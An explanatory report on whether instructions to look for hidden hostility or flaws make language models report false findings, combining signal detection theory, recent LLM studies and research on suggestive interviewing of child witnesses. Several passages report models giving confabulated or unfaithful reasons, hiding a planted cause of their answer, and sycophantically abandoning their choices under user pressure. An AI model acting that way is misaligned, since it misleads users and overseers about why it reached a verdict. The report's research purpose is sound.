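# How detection-oriented instructions make language models find hidden meanings that are not there

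## What does it mean for a model to find something that is not there?

A detection instruction is a prompt that tells a language model to look for something specific and hidden, such as hostility, deceit or a flaw. Companies use these prompts in moderation tools, code reviewers, and chat assistants that watch for signs of illness in their users. Often the model is told to look for a hidden meaning, which is an intention or message that a text conveys without stating it. This report examines whether the instruction itself can make a model detect things that are not there. Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would vary only the instruction to look for concealed hostility and count the false findings in harmless messages. The evidence comes from related tasks (code review, hate speech detection, lie detection, and assistants in public use) and applies only partly to private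 messages.

Suppose a colleague writes, "Thanks for finally sending this." If asked for a neutral summary, a model might answer that the sender has received something and is grateful for it. If told to find hidden hostility, the same model might answer that "finally" is a veiled rebuke and that the sender resents a string of missed deadlines, though the message mentions none. If the sender was only relieved that a file had gone through after some trouble, the second answer is a false alarm, or false positive, because the model reported something that wasn't there.

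The order could have produced that answer by lowering the model's criterion, the amount of evidence a judge requires before reporting a detection. The word "finally" is weak evidence of irritation under either request, but it may be enough under the order.

The instruction could also have changed the model's sensitivity, which is how well it tells real cases from harmless ones, regardless of how readily it reports them. Sensitivity might improve, because a model told to look for barbs might notice an adverb it could ignore when summarizing, and so separate sarcastic thanks from sincere thanks more accurately. It might also get worse if the model focuses on features, such as brevity, that friendly and hostile messages share.

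The missed deadlines are a confabulated reason, one that plausibly explains the verdict but refers to something not in the material. An instruction to find hostility, especially one that asks for evidence, may lead a model to give such reasons even when its verdict is right.

### Counting hits and false alarms

One answer to one message cannot separate a changed criterion from a changed sensitivity. That takes many messages, some hostile and some harmless, and a count of the reports in each group. The hit rate, H, is the share of real cases that the judge reports; machine-learning papers call it recall. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that the judge reports. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception and later to lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts, turns these two rates into separate measures of sensitivity (d') and criterion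 (c):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Every message gives the judge some impression of hostility, strong or faint. The impressions from harmless messages form one bell curve, and those from hostile messages form a second, overlapping curve further to the right. The judge reports a message as hostile when the impression exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two peaks is d', and a d' of zero means that the judge cannot tell the groups apart. The measure c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive for a cautious judge and negative for one that reports readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors drop the minus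 sign from the formula for c, which reverses that reading. They also warn that d' is independent of the cut-off only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which a plain yes-or-no test cannot check. Small changes in d' therefore deserve less weight than large ones.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm has a model check 1,000 messages for hostility, and 20 of them are hostile. The base rate, meaning the share of messages that really are hostile, is 2%. The firm tries a cautious prompt and then a suspicious one.

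| | Cautious prompt | Suspicious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| Hostile messages reported | 16 | 18 |
| Harmless messages reported | 98 | 196 |
| Precision | 14% | 8.4% |

Precision is the share of reported cases that are real. With the suspicious prompt, the model finds two more hostile messages but also wrongly flags 98 more innocent ones. Its d' is unchanged, so it is no better at reading the messages. A prompt that improved its reading might raise the hit rate to 0.90 and leave the false alarm rate at 0.10. d' would then rise to 2.56, and the model would find the same 18 hostile messages with 98 false reports instead of 196.

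The suspicious prompt's precision is low mainly because hostile messages are rare. If half of the 1,000 messages were hostile, the prompt would yield 450 true reports and 100 false ones, a precision of 82%. A developer who tests a prompt on an evenly split set can therefore get a misleadingly high precision and then release the prompt into a mailbox where hostility is rare. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because in the mailbox with 20 hostile messages, a model that never reported anything would be right 98% of the time.

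### How far wording moves each measure

Stanislaw and Todorov cite a finding about juries that shows the same pattern as the invented example. Different definitions of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but did not affect their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

For language models, the closest measurement concerns refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models fixed sets of safe and unsafe requests and varied the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower criterion c means a greater readiness to refuse. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the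 refusal prompts in all 13 models. Making prompts more specific lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44, and then adding a fallback rule, such as refusing when unsure, lowered it to 0.36. Across these changes, d', which measures how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

Sensitivity varied a little with what the prompt stressed, from about 2.25 to 2.46, though few of those differences were reliable. The three most capable models also received only 28 to 30 requests each, and refusing a request is different from accusing its author. Still, detection instructions commonly include "when in doubt, flag it," which is the same kind of fallback rule that lowered the criterion here.

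Hints about how often the target occurs have a similar effect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models from six families whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% were AI-written. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and never away from it. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer regardless. On average, c shifted by 1.19, while d' changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction. Laubrock concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a tester can't measure it once for a model and rely on that value. An instruction to look for hostility may also act as a hint that hostility is likely, even though it gives no percentage.

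Material other than the instruction can also shift the criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied only the accompanying account of how carefully another model had done the work. With no account, the checkers wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. With a long, detailed account, they rejected 60%, while d' rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The checkers caught nearly every planted error in both conditions, so almost all the additional rejections were of correct recommendations.

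### Reasons that arrive with the verdict

The formulas measure verdicts, not the reasons given for them. Psychologists have long documented people giving reasons they could not have known to be true. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, uses Coltheart and Turner's definition, in which a person who has no access to the answer gives one anyway, instead of saying "I don't know", and does not intend to deceive. Its classic example is an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that neurological patients who confabulate believe what they say. It also suggests a structural analogue in language models, which produce probable-sounding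 explanations without access to the process that led to the output. On that account, a confabulated reason is not evidence that the model is lying.

In an example from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 compared two replies and chose B because it tried to steer the conversation towards practical steps. When calmly told that it had preferred A, the model praised A as direct and called B a confusing tangent. This was unusual for DeepSeek-V3, which caught 99 of 100 such switches in a pilot. In the main experiment, nine of fifteen models almost always noticed the switches, and the other six accepted between 4% and 33% of them. But some of the models' success depended on being able to see their earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when its first answer was only a choice, without reasoning.

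In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted the cause of a model's answer by inserting a line into the working notes that three models write before answering. The line told the model to leave an obvious item, such as Einstein, off a list because it hated humans. The models mostly complied. When asked why the item was missing, they acknowledged the planted line in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and otherwise gave reasons such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. With a milder planted reason, one of the three models acknowledged it 71% of the time.

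These experiments show that a stated reason can read well without being what produced the verdict. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes this as the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. Stated reasons can still be useful. In the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, the checker named the requirement the recommendation had actually broken for 98% of the errors it caught. Those errors were real and the evidence for them was in the text, whereas a model that reports hostility in a harmless message has no such evidence to name.

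Passing the report and its reasons to a second model may not help much. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to check answers to questions about images. Adding an ordinary justification to wrong answers lowered the rejection rate from 42% to 30%. The explanations made the models more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear average change in d', a measure of how well the models distinguished between the two.

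### Why intention is hard to check

Laubrock chose authorship as a test case because the right answer is known for every text. Chen and colleagues knew which recommendations were wrong because they had planted the errors. A sender's intention can't be checked against a known answer. The colleague who wrote "Thanks for finally sending this" can deny any hostility, but a hostile colleague would probably deny it too. The words fit both cases, so rereading them more closely doesn't help. Facts outside the message might help, such as whether the file was late or how this person thanks other people, but a model that sees only the message doesn't have them.

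How a checker treats missing evidence therefore matters a great deal. Even when Chen and colleagues labelled all the evidence clearly, about half of the remaining false alarms came from checkers that treated "not proven" as "wrong". A checker that applied this rule to intentions would judge almost any message to be ill-intentioned, since hardly any message proves good will.

Whether the model is wrong also depends on what it claims. "A reader could take this as curt" may be true of a friendly note. "The sender is hostile" is a claim about a person, and it is false if the sender was not hostile. To count false claims of the second kind, testers need a clean control, a test item known to contain nothing to detect. This is easy to arrange when the model is looking for a planted bug, but when it is judging intention, the tester has to know how the message came to be written.

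### Loaded questions

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, then to follow instructions by imitating example dialogues, and then to give answers that human or AI raters prefer. One known by-product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want or believe. In Wu's experiment, the models that had corrected a false account of their choice gave up that same choice at a median rate of 91% when the user pressed them.

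A user can convey the wanted answer without any pressure, by asking a question that presupposes it. "Where is the insult?" presupposes that there is one, unlike "Is there an insult here?" *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on queries built from about 13,000 factual claims. The queries came in five grades of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. Models from 2025 that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the strongest grade. Of 240 failures that the researchers read, from two models, about 12% contained invented evidence, nearly all of it where the user had asked for evidence-based writing. A detection instruction that ends "quote the passages that show it" makes a similar demand for evidence.

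Training a model to distrust its user's presuppositions can also make it reject true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods that caught more false presuppositions consistently did worse on questions whose presuppositions were true, largely because their fact-checking step rejected whatever it could not verify.

A suggestive question not only takes something for granted but also introduces information that the person being questioned has not given. For example, "Is she still angry about the late report?" introduces both the anger and the lateness. By asking questions like this, some interviewers led child witnesses to describe events that had never happened.

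## What did suggestive interviewing do to child witnesses?

The best-known of these interviews come from the McMartin Preschool case, which began in Manhattan Beach, California, in 1983. Interviewers under contract to the state alleged that 369 children had been abused at the school. Some of the children described events so bizarre that critics doubted they were possible and began asking how the interviewers had obtained the stories. Nine children eventually testified, and the trials ended in 1990 without a conviction.

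In the 1980s, the psychologist Gail Goodman found that children as young as four rejected suggestions of abuse close to 100% of the time. Lyon notes in *The New Wave in Children's Suggestibility Research* (1999) that Goodman acknowledged her interviews lacked much that real investigations contain, including repeated questioning over a long period and suggestions about the character of the accused. The day-care cases led psychologists including Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck to add those features to experiments.

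### What the McMartin interviewers did

Garven, Wood and colleagues took their interviewing techniques in *More than suggestion* (1998) from transcripts of the McMartin interviews. The simplest was the suggestive question, as when one interviewer asked a child to remember "the naked pictures" although the child had not mentioned pictures or nakedness.

Interviewers also told children what other people had said. One showed a child a photograph of classmates and said they had all already come in and told the school's secrets, which would have made a child with nothing to tell different from the rest.

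Interviewers praised or criticized children depending on their answers. They told children who agreed with a suggestion how smart they were and how much they were helping. One interviewer asked a child who denied everything whether the child was going to be stupid, or be smart and help.

Sometimes an interviewer repeated a question the child had already answered. In the first example, the child shook their head when asked about pictures. The interviewer asked again, got the same response, and suggested that the child think about it for a while because the memory might come back. Most children would conclude from this that "no" was the wrong answer.

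Finally, interviewers invited children to speculate. When a child reported nothing, an interviewer might bring out a puppet and ask what the puppet thought a teacher could have done, a question the child could answer without remembering anything.

### Testing the techniques

In the experiment, a man visited a day-care centre and read a story to the children. A week later, interviewers questioned 66 of the children, aged three to six, and included eight questions about things he had never done. They asked 30 children only suggestive questions. With the other 36, they also used the McMartin techniques, praising accusations and showing disappointment at denials. Garven and colleagues found that the first group accused the visitor in 17% of their answers and the second group in 58%.

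Both figures are false alarm rates, since the visitor had done none of it. Even the children with the lower rate heard questions that suggested wrongdoing, so that rate is not a baseline for ordinary questioning. The extra 41 points came from what the interviewers did besides asking the questions.

To explain the difference, the researchers proposed the SIRR model, named for its four parts: suggestive questions, social influence, reinforcement, and removal from direct experience. Suggestive questions give the child the content of an accusation. Social influence, such as the claim that other children have already told, gives the child a reason to accept it. Reinforcement means rewarding the wanted answer and punishing the unwanted one. Repeating a question the child has already answered is arguably a mild punishment for the first answer. Removal from direct experience means asking the child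 to pretend, guess or use puppets, which lets the child answer without consulting memory. The researchers meant the model to apply to adults too, and they judged social influence and reinforcement to be more powerful than suggestive questions alone.

The experiment used the techniques together, so it could not show which of them mattered. *The Effects of Reinforcement on Children's Mundane and Fantastic Claims* (Garven, Wood and Malpass, 2000) therefore tested reinforcement and information about what other witnesses had said separately. The researchers interviewed 120 children aged five to seven about another classroom visitor. Children who received reinforcement made false allegations 35% of the time, compared with 12% for the controls.

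The interviewers also asked about fantastic events, such as leaving school in a helicopter. Children in the control group agreed to these only 5% of the time, less often than to the ordinary misdeeds, as expected if they were judging plausibility. Reinforced children agreed 52% of the time. Praise seems to have removed that check, which may help explain why the day-care cases included such strange stories.

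These children repeated their allegations in a second interview, when the interviewers had stopped rewarding answers, which suggests that they were not just playing along for praise. They may have come to believe what they had said, or they may have wanted to be consistent. Either way, a later, neutral interviewer would have heard the same accusation with no sign of how it had arisen.

Lyon describes two experiments in which preschoolers affirmed invented events after repeated interviews. Ceci and colleagues asked children seven to ten times over ten weeks to think hard about whether various events had ever happened to them, including an invented one in which they caught a hand in a mousetrap and went to hospital. By the end, 58% of the children had told a false story about at least one invented event. One boy said that his brother had pushed him, that his father had been collecting firewood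 in the basement and that his own index finger had been bandaged. Bruck and colleagues interviewed 16 children about two real events and two invented ones. If a child denied an event, the interviewer asked the child to pretend it had happened and kept asking questions. The interviewers also used peer pressure and repeated false information. By the third interview, most of the children had agreed that all four events had happened.

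### Sam Stone

What a child hears about a person beforehand can also contribute to a false report. *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995) recounts the case of a Texas man on death row. A young girl had testified that she saw him with blood on his shirt and a weapon in his hand. Her mother had often told her that he was a bad man, and interviewers had questioned her relentlessly. Years later, 12 days before the planned execution, the girl swore that she had not known at first whether the red stain was blood or chili. The man worked in a salsa factory, as her mother did, and people there often had red on their clothes. The girl had said she was certain because she thought the adults wanted her to be. She had seen a real stain, but what she had heard about the man helped lead her to call it blood. A court stayed the execution, and the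 man eventually went free.

To separate the effect of such an expectation from that of later questioning, Leichtman and Ceci staged the same event for 176 children aged three to six, in eight day-care classrooms. A man called Sam Stone came in during story time, said the story was one of his favourites, walked around the room and waved goodbye. He stayed about two minutes and damaged nothing.

The children were in one of four conditions. In the stereotype condition, research assistants spent the month before the visit telling the children 12 stories about Sam Stone, a kind man who was always breaking things. In the suggestion condition, interviewers told the children in four interviews after the visit that he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear. A third group got both treatments, and a control group got neither and had only neutral interviews.

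In the first suggestive interview, the interviewer showed each child a torn book and a stained bear and asked who had done it. From the second interview onwards, the questions presupposed that Sam Stone was guilty. One was "Did Sam Stone rip the book with his hands, or did he use scissors?" Both of the offered answers imply that he ripped the book, just as any location given in answer to "Where is the insult?" implies that there is one.

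Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child to tell her everything that had happened. She then said that she had heard something about a book and about a teddy bear, and asked whether the child knew anything about that. If the child accused Sam Stone, she asked whether the child had seen it with their own eyes. If the answer was yes, she challenged it gently: "You didn't really see him," did you? These are the results for the three- and four-year-olds:

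| Condition | Volunteered a misdeed | Reported one when asked about the book or bear | Claimed to have seen it | Maintained this when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stereotype | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Suggestion | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The first column counts children, and the others mostly count answers, two per child. The five- and six-year-olds did better. None of them volunteered a misdeed in the control and stereotype conditions, but 14% did after suggestion and 30% after both treatments. In the control condition, only two of their 54 answers about the book and bear accused Sam Stone, and the children dropped both accusations when the interviewer asked what they had seen.

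Children who had heard only the stereotype told no false stories until someone mentioned the book and the bear. The younger ones then blamed Sam Stone in more than a third of their answers, although nobody had told them that he damaged either one. They knew that he broke things, and they had just heard that something might have happened to a book.

The volunteered accusations are more surprising because, as Leichtman and Ceci note, false suggestions had usually affected answers to specific questions and rarely free accounts. An open question is a good way to find out what a child remembers, but it cannot filter out what earlier interviewers suggested. The children also embellished. One described Sam Stone soaking the bear in hot water in a bathroom and then rubbing crayon on it. Interviewers had mentioned a bathroom and crayons as possibilities, but the child added the hot water.

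It is less clear why the children made these reports. They may have pictured the scene when questioned repeatedly and later mistaken the picture for a memory, or they may have trusted the adults' version over their own. Leichtman and Ceci think the children may have deferred to the adults first and become confused later, but they did not design the experiment to distinguish the two explanations. They assigned whole classrooms to conditions to keep children in different conditions from discussing the study with each other. With eight classrooms, some of the differences between conditions could come from the classrooms rather than the treatment, though classroom differences alone are unlikely to explain effects this large.

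### Could adults tell which accounts were true?

Leichtman and Ceci showed videotapes of three children from the group that received both treatments to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. A three-year-old girl said that Sam Stone had thrown things in the air, ripped a book, dirtied a bear and brought along a second Sam Stone. A four-year-old girl correctly said that he had come in, said hello and walked around. A five-year-old boy gave an accurate account at first but, when asked, described the ripped page and a bear painted with ice cream.

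The professionals rated the first girl the most credible and the accurate girl the least credible. They correctly doubted that there had been two Sam Stones, but were fairly confident that he had ripped a book. When the researchers combined hits and false alarms across the four claimed events, d' was close to zero, so the professionals could not tell true claims from false ones. Audiences totalling more than 1,500 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers who saw the same tapes did no better.

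Three children are too few for a general estimate, and the researchers chose the tapes themselves. All three children also seemed confident, so adults could not use confidence to judge who was accurate. Even so, the result weakens the idea that adults can recognize a false account when they hear one. Credibility ratings rose with the amount of detail, and the least accurate child gave the most detail.

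### The abuse that goes unreported

Nothing bad happened during Sam Stone's visit, so the study measured false alarms but could not measure how often interviewers would uncover a real misdeed. Lyon, a law professor, thinks this whole line of research is biased in the same way. Abused children often stay silent out of fear, embarrassment or loyalty to the abuser, who is usually someone close to them, and young children recall little without help. An interviewer who avoids every pointed question will therefore miss many victims, even though few of the reports they obtain will be false.

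Lyon's best evidence is a study by Saywitz, Goodman and colleagues that measured both kinds of error. They asked 72 girls, aged five and seven, about a recent medical check-up, which had included an external genital examination for half of the girls and a check for curvature of the spine for the other half. An interviewer first asked each girl to describe the check-up in her own words, and later asked directly about touch while pointing to a doll. The table gives the results for one of the two questions about touch. Sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) are calculated here from the study's counts, with a standard small correction because the formulas cannot handle a rate of zero.

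| | Free account | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 22% (8 of 36) | 86% (31 of 36) |
| False alarm rate | 0% (0 of 36) | 2.9% (1 of 35) |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Criterion (c) | +1.5 | +0.3 |

The direct question made the girls readier to report, as a lower criterion would. But it also separated the two groups better, because many girls remembered the examination and had not mentioned it. The second question about touch had a similar effect, raising hits from 11% to 69% and false alarms from 0% to 5.6%. The d' values are rough because there were so few false reports, but they show that a pointed question can improve detection, which the Sam Stone design could not reveal.

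Saywitz and colleagues took these results to mean that the greater danger was children not reporting most of the touching. Bruck, testifying in a day-care case, called the study meaningless because real investigators question children repeatedly and under pressure. She also gave great weight to the three girls who made false reports, one of whom added that the doctor had used a long stick.

How much false reports matter depends partly on the base rate of abuse among the children questioned. In Lyon's example, an interviewing method gets a report of abuse from 30% of abused children and 10% of children who were not abused. If half of 100 children are victims, the method yields 15 true reports and five false ones, so 25% of the reports are false. If 80 of the 100 are victims, it yields 24 true reports and two false ones, so only 8% are false. Lyon argues that the second case is closer to practice,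 because investigators usually question children they already have some reason to suspect are victims.

When victims are rare, the same arithmetic gives the opposite result, as it did for the mailbox with few hostile messages. Even the far more accurate direct question about the check-up would produce as many false reports as true ones if only about 3% of the girls had had the examination. A method that is defensible when investigators have good reason to suspect that a child was abused can therefore do great harm when they use it on every child in a school.

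Ceci and the legal scholar Richard Friedman replied to Lyon in 2000, in *The Suggestibility of Children*. Their argument used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

In Lyon's example, the ratio of hits to false alarms is 30 to 10. If there was a 50% chance of abuse beforehand, a report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. That may be ample reason to investigate further, but a criminal conviction requires much more. Ceci and Friedman argued that, because the burden of proof is so high, even a small chance of a false allegation can be enough for reasonable doubt.

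Suppose a jury should convict only at a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If the jury starts from even odds and has no other evidence, the hit rate for the report must be at least 19 times the false alarm rate. With a hit rate of 30%, the false alarm rate would have to be below 1.6%. The direct question about the check-up meets this standard, with a ratio of about 30, but one more false report among those 35 girls would have cut the ratio to 15, which is too low.

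The reply shows that the acceptable rate of false reports depends on what someone will do with them, but it does not refute Lyon's point about missed abuse. A social worker deciding whether to ask more questions can tolerate many more false reports than a jury can. Lyon had made a related objection to Ceci's comparison of suggestive interviewing to a drug that cures some cancer patients and gives cancer to some healthy people. Ceci thought it obvious that nobody should give such a drug to everyone. Lyon answered that it depends on how many people it cures and how many it harms.

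Ceci and Friedman also disagreed with Lyon about how often real interviews resemble the experiments. They held that suggestive techniques are common. Lyon objected that much of the evidence came from transcripts that defence lawyers had sent to the researchers, and cited a study that found only three interviews out of 42 in which the interviewer told the child that someone else had reported the abuse. *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) later analysed 54 interviews from these two cases and from a child protection service. Suggestive techniques were much more common in the two day-care cases than in the child protection service's interviews, which confirms what critics had said about the day-care interviews but also makes them a poor guide to routine ones.

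### Open questions first

Interviewers can use both open and pointed questions by asking the open ones first. The best-known procedure of this kind is the NICHD protocol, which Michael Lamb and colleagues developed at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. The interviewer begins with ground rules and friendly conversation, then has the child practise describing an ordinary event, such as a recent holiday. The interviewer asks why the child has come only after this practice, and then asks the child to describe everything that happened.

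The interviewer first follows up on what the child has said, for example by asking to hear more about a man the child mentioned. The interviewer then asks specific questions about details already mentioned, such as when or where something took place. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions come last, and only for essential information that is still missing. After such a question, the interviewer returns to an open request so that the child can expand a bare "yes" into an account in their own words. Some designs for prompting language models resemble this order.

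In the check-up study, children's free accounts contained no false reports of touch but missed most of the real touching, and the direct question recovered much of what was missing. Asking for a free account first therefore keeps its accuracy, adds the detail that direct questions recover, and leaves a record of what the child said before anyone introduced new information. That record is lost if the suggestion comes first, as when the Sam Stone children answered an open question by repeating an accusation an interviewer had already made.

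The protocol clearly changes the questions interviewers ask. In a 2007 review, Lamb and colleagues reported that interviewers who used it asked at least three times as many open questions, and about half as many suggestive and choice questions, as interviewers in comparable cases without it. These figures don't measure whether the children's answers were true. In a real investigation, researchers seldom know what happened to the child, so they cannot count hits and false alarms as they can after a staged visit.

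The ground rules deal with a child's assumption that an adult's question must have an answer and that the adult already knows it. The interviewer tells the child that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, that the child should correct any mistakes, and that the interviewer was not there and does not know what happened. To let the child practise, the interviewer may then ask for the name of a dog the child has never met, or deliberately get the child's age wrong and wait for a correction. In a 1996 experiment, Mulder and Vrij found that explaining such rules reduced children's errors on misleading questions.

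But a ground rule given after weeks of suggestion may do little. The final interviewer in the Sam Stone study told every child that she had not been there that day, and 46% of the younger children who had received both treatments still volunteered an account of a misdeed. In the mousetrap experiment, the interviewer warned the children that only some of the events had really happened, but more than half still told at least one false story. Both groups had spent weeks hearing or thinking about the false events, so the results are weaker evidence about ground rules given in a first interview, where the protocol places them.

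Many professionals do not work in this order. *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody and child maltreatment* (Zumbach, Brubacher and colleagues, 2022) examined six sets of guidelines for assessing the risk of child maltreatment, and only two recommended or mentioned the NICHD protocol. *Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices* (Erens, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) surveyed staff at the Dutch hotline for child abuse and domestic violence. About 95% knew that suggestion can influence memories, but 64% rejected the statement that interviewers should use directive questions only after exhausting the open ones. The survey offered no "I don't know" option, so some respondents may have been guessing.

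## Does telling a model to look for faults make it report more false ones?

In the Sam Stone study, every child saw the same short visit, so differences in their reports came mostly from what adults had told them. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to test language models in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models the same pieces of code many times, changed only the words around the code, and counted how often the models reported a security flaw. This is probably the cleanest controlled test of a detection instruction so far.

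The main test set contained 435 flawed C or C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts as controls. Each model acted as a security reviewer and returned a yes-or-no verdict, a line number and an explanation of at most ten words. The baseline was a neutral request to review the code and identify whether it was safe or vulnerable.

### Checking for compliance or looking for violations

In one comparison, the models were told to analyse the code either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". The second wording, a detection instruction, raised the average hit rate across the eight models by 16.1 points, from 69% with a neutral request to 85%. The request to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5 points.

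Asking for violations also raised the average false alarm rate, from about 65% to 85%. (These averages are calculated here from the study's full results.) The table shows how each model's results changed when the request asked about violations instead of compliance.

| Model | Change in hit rate (points) | Change in false alarm rate (points) | False alarm rate when asked for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
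| Llama 4 Maverick | +15.0 | +10.6 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 | +29.7 | +25.7 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +22.0 | +19.7 | 64% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +30.4 | +30.4 | 75% |
| Mistral Small 3 | +26.0 | +15.3 | 96% |
| GPT 5.2 | +11.5 | +13.8 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.9 | +23.4 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.6 | +7.6 | 94% |

False alarms rose in every model, and in the three commercial models at the bottom of the table they rose more than hits did. When asked for violations, Llama 4 flagged 431 of the 435 harmless functions.

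The researchers also tested the models on 1,242 flawed Java functions and 970 flawed Python functions. All eight models flagged more of these functions when asked for violations, so the effect isn't limited to one programming language. Neither set contained harmless code, so these tests could not measure false alarms.

The two wordings set different tasks, which weakens this comparison. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the wordings are "not logically equivalent". Code can break a guideline without being open to attack. A model that found such a breach and answered "vulnerable" would have done roughly what the instruction asked, but the scoring would count a false alarm. The answer form asked whether the code was vulnerable, which should have limited the confusion, but some of the 20 points may still come from models answering a different question.

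### A warning and a reminder

A second comparison avoids this problem because both versions used the neutral request, each with a different sentence about consequences before it. One warned that failing to identify vulnerable code could lead to a security breach. The other said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development moving and prevents "unnecessary delays from false alarms".

The warning changed little, with an average hit rate 0.2 points lower than with the neutral request alone. The reminder about delays cut the hit rate by 25.4 points and the false alarm rate by about the same amount. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3, whose hit rate fell from 52% to 11% and false alarm rate from 49% to 7%.

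Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with the danger of missing something, so the warning added nothing new. Keeping a project on schedule, by contrast, is not usually a consideration in such a review. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, even the "neutral" request made the models fairly suspicious, which would fit the false alarm rate of 65%.

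### Why hits and false alarms moved together

For each model and each pair of wordings, Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in the false alarm rate against the change in the hit rate. The 48 points, which include the author and prior-verdict conditions described below, lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.994 (r = 0.965). For each percentage point that the hit rate rose, the false alarm rate also rose by about one percentage point.

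Precision hardly changed either. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so a model that guessed at random would have a precision of about 50%. Precision stayed between 49% and 55% in the author and prior-verdict conditions, and ranged from 45% to 61% with the wordings about tasks and consequences. The researchers compare the wording to a volume knob because it makes a model more or less likely to say "vulnerable" without making it better at finding vulnerable code.

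This is a fair description of the results, but the models were already close to chance on this test set with the neutral request. Their sensitivity (d'), calculated here from the published rates, ranged from about −0.1 to 0.5, while the models in the studies of refusals and restaurant recommendations scored above 2.

A model with a d' of zero cannot tell flawed code from harmless code, so it flags the same share of each at any cut-off. If a prompt's wording changes how readily the model reports flaws, both rates must change by the same amount, and precision must stay at the base rate of 50%. A slope near 1 is therefore expected for models like these and tells us little about models that can do the task.

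For a judge that discriminates well, the number of false alarms that come with extra hits depends on where the cut-off starts. The model in the invented mailbox example has a d' of 2.12. If it starts out very cautious, with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1.7%, relaxing the cut-off until it catches 80% of the hostile messages raises the false alarm rate by about eight percentage points. If it already catches 90% and wrongly flags 20%, relaxing the cut-off until it catches 95% raises the false alarm rate by about 12 points. The first change is a good trade and the second a poor one, though sensitivity stays the same in both.

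A detection instruction could also improve sensitivity, as the direct question did in the check-up study, but that question drew on what the girls already remembered. Most of the models had little such knowledge of the C and C++ functions to draw on. The experiment therefore shows that asking for violations can make models more likely to flag code, but not how many false alarms the same request would cause in a task they do well.

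### Who wrote the code, and what a scanner concluded

The remaining conditions kept the neutral request and added a statement about the code's history. One described the author as either a newly hired graduate or a principal security engineer who had worked on Project Zero, Google's well-known vulnerability research team. Another concerned speed rather than security, and described the author as either a newcomer whose earlier contribution had been rejected as inefficient or a long-time contributor known for making software run faster.

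The five open-source models, the first five in the table, reported more flaws when the author sounded less accomplished. On the C and C++ code, their hit rates averaged 18 points higher when the code was attributed to the new graduate rather than the security engineer, and 24 points higher when it was attributed to the inefficient newcomer rather than the long-time contributor. Llama 3.3 showed the largest difference in the second comparison, with a hit rate 46 points higher and a false alarm rate 45 points higher. The descriptions of the author's general ability led the models to report specific flaws, much as the stories about Sam Stone's clumsiness led to specific accusations against him.

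The commercial models reacted less to authorship on average, though an average can hide opposing changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 12 flawed functions only when the graduate had supposedly written them and 15 others only when the engineer had. GPT 5.2 found slightly more flaws and raised more false alarms in the engineer's code than in the graduate's.

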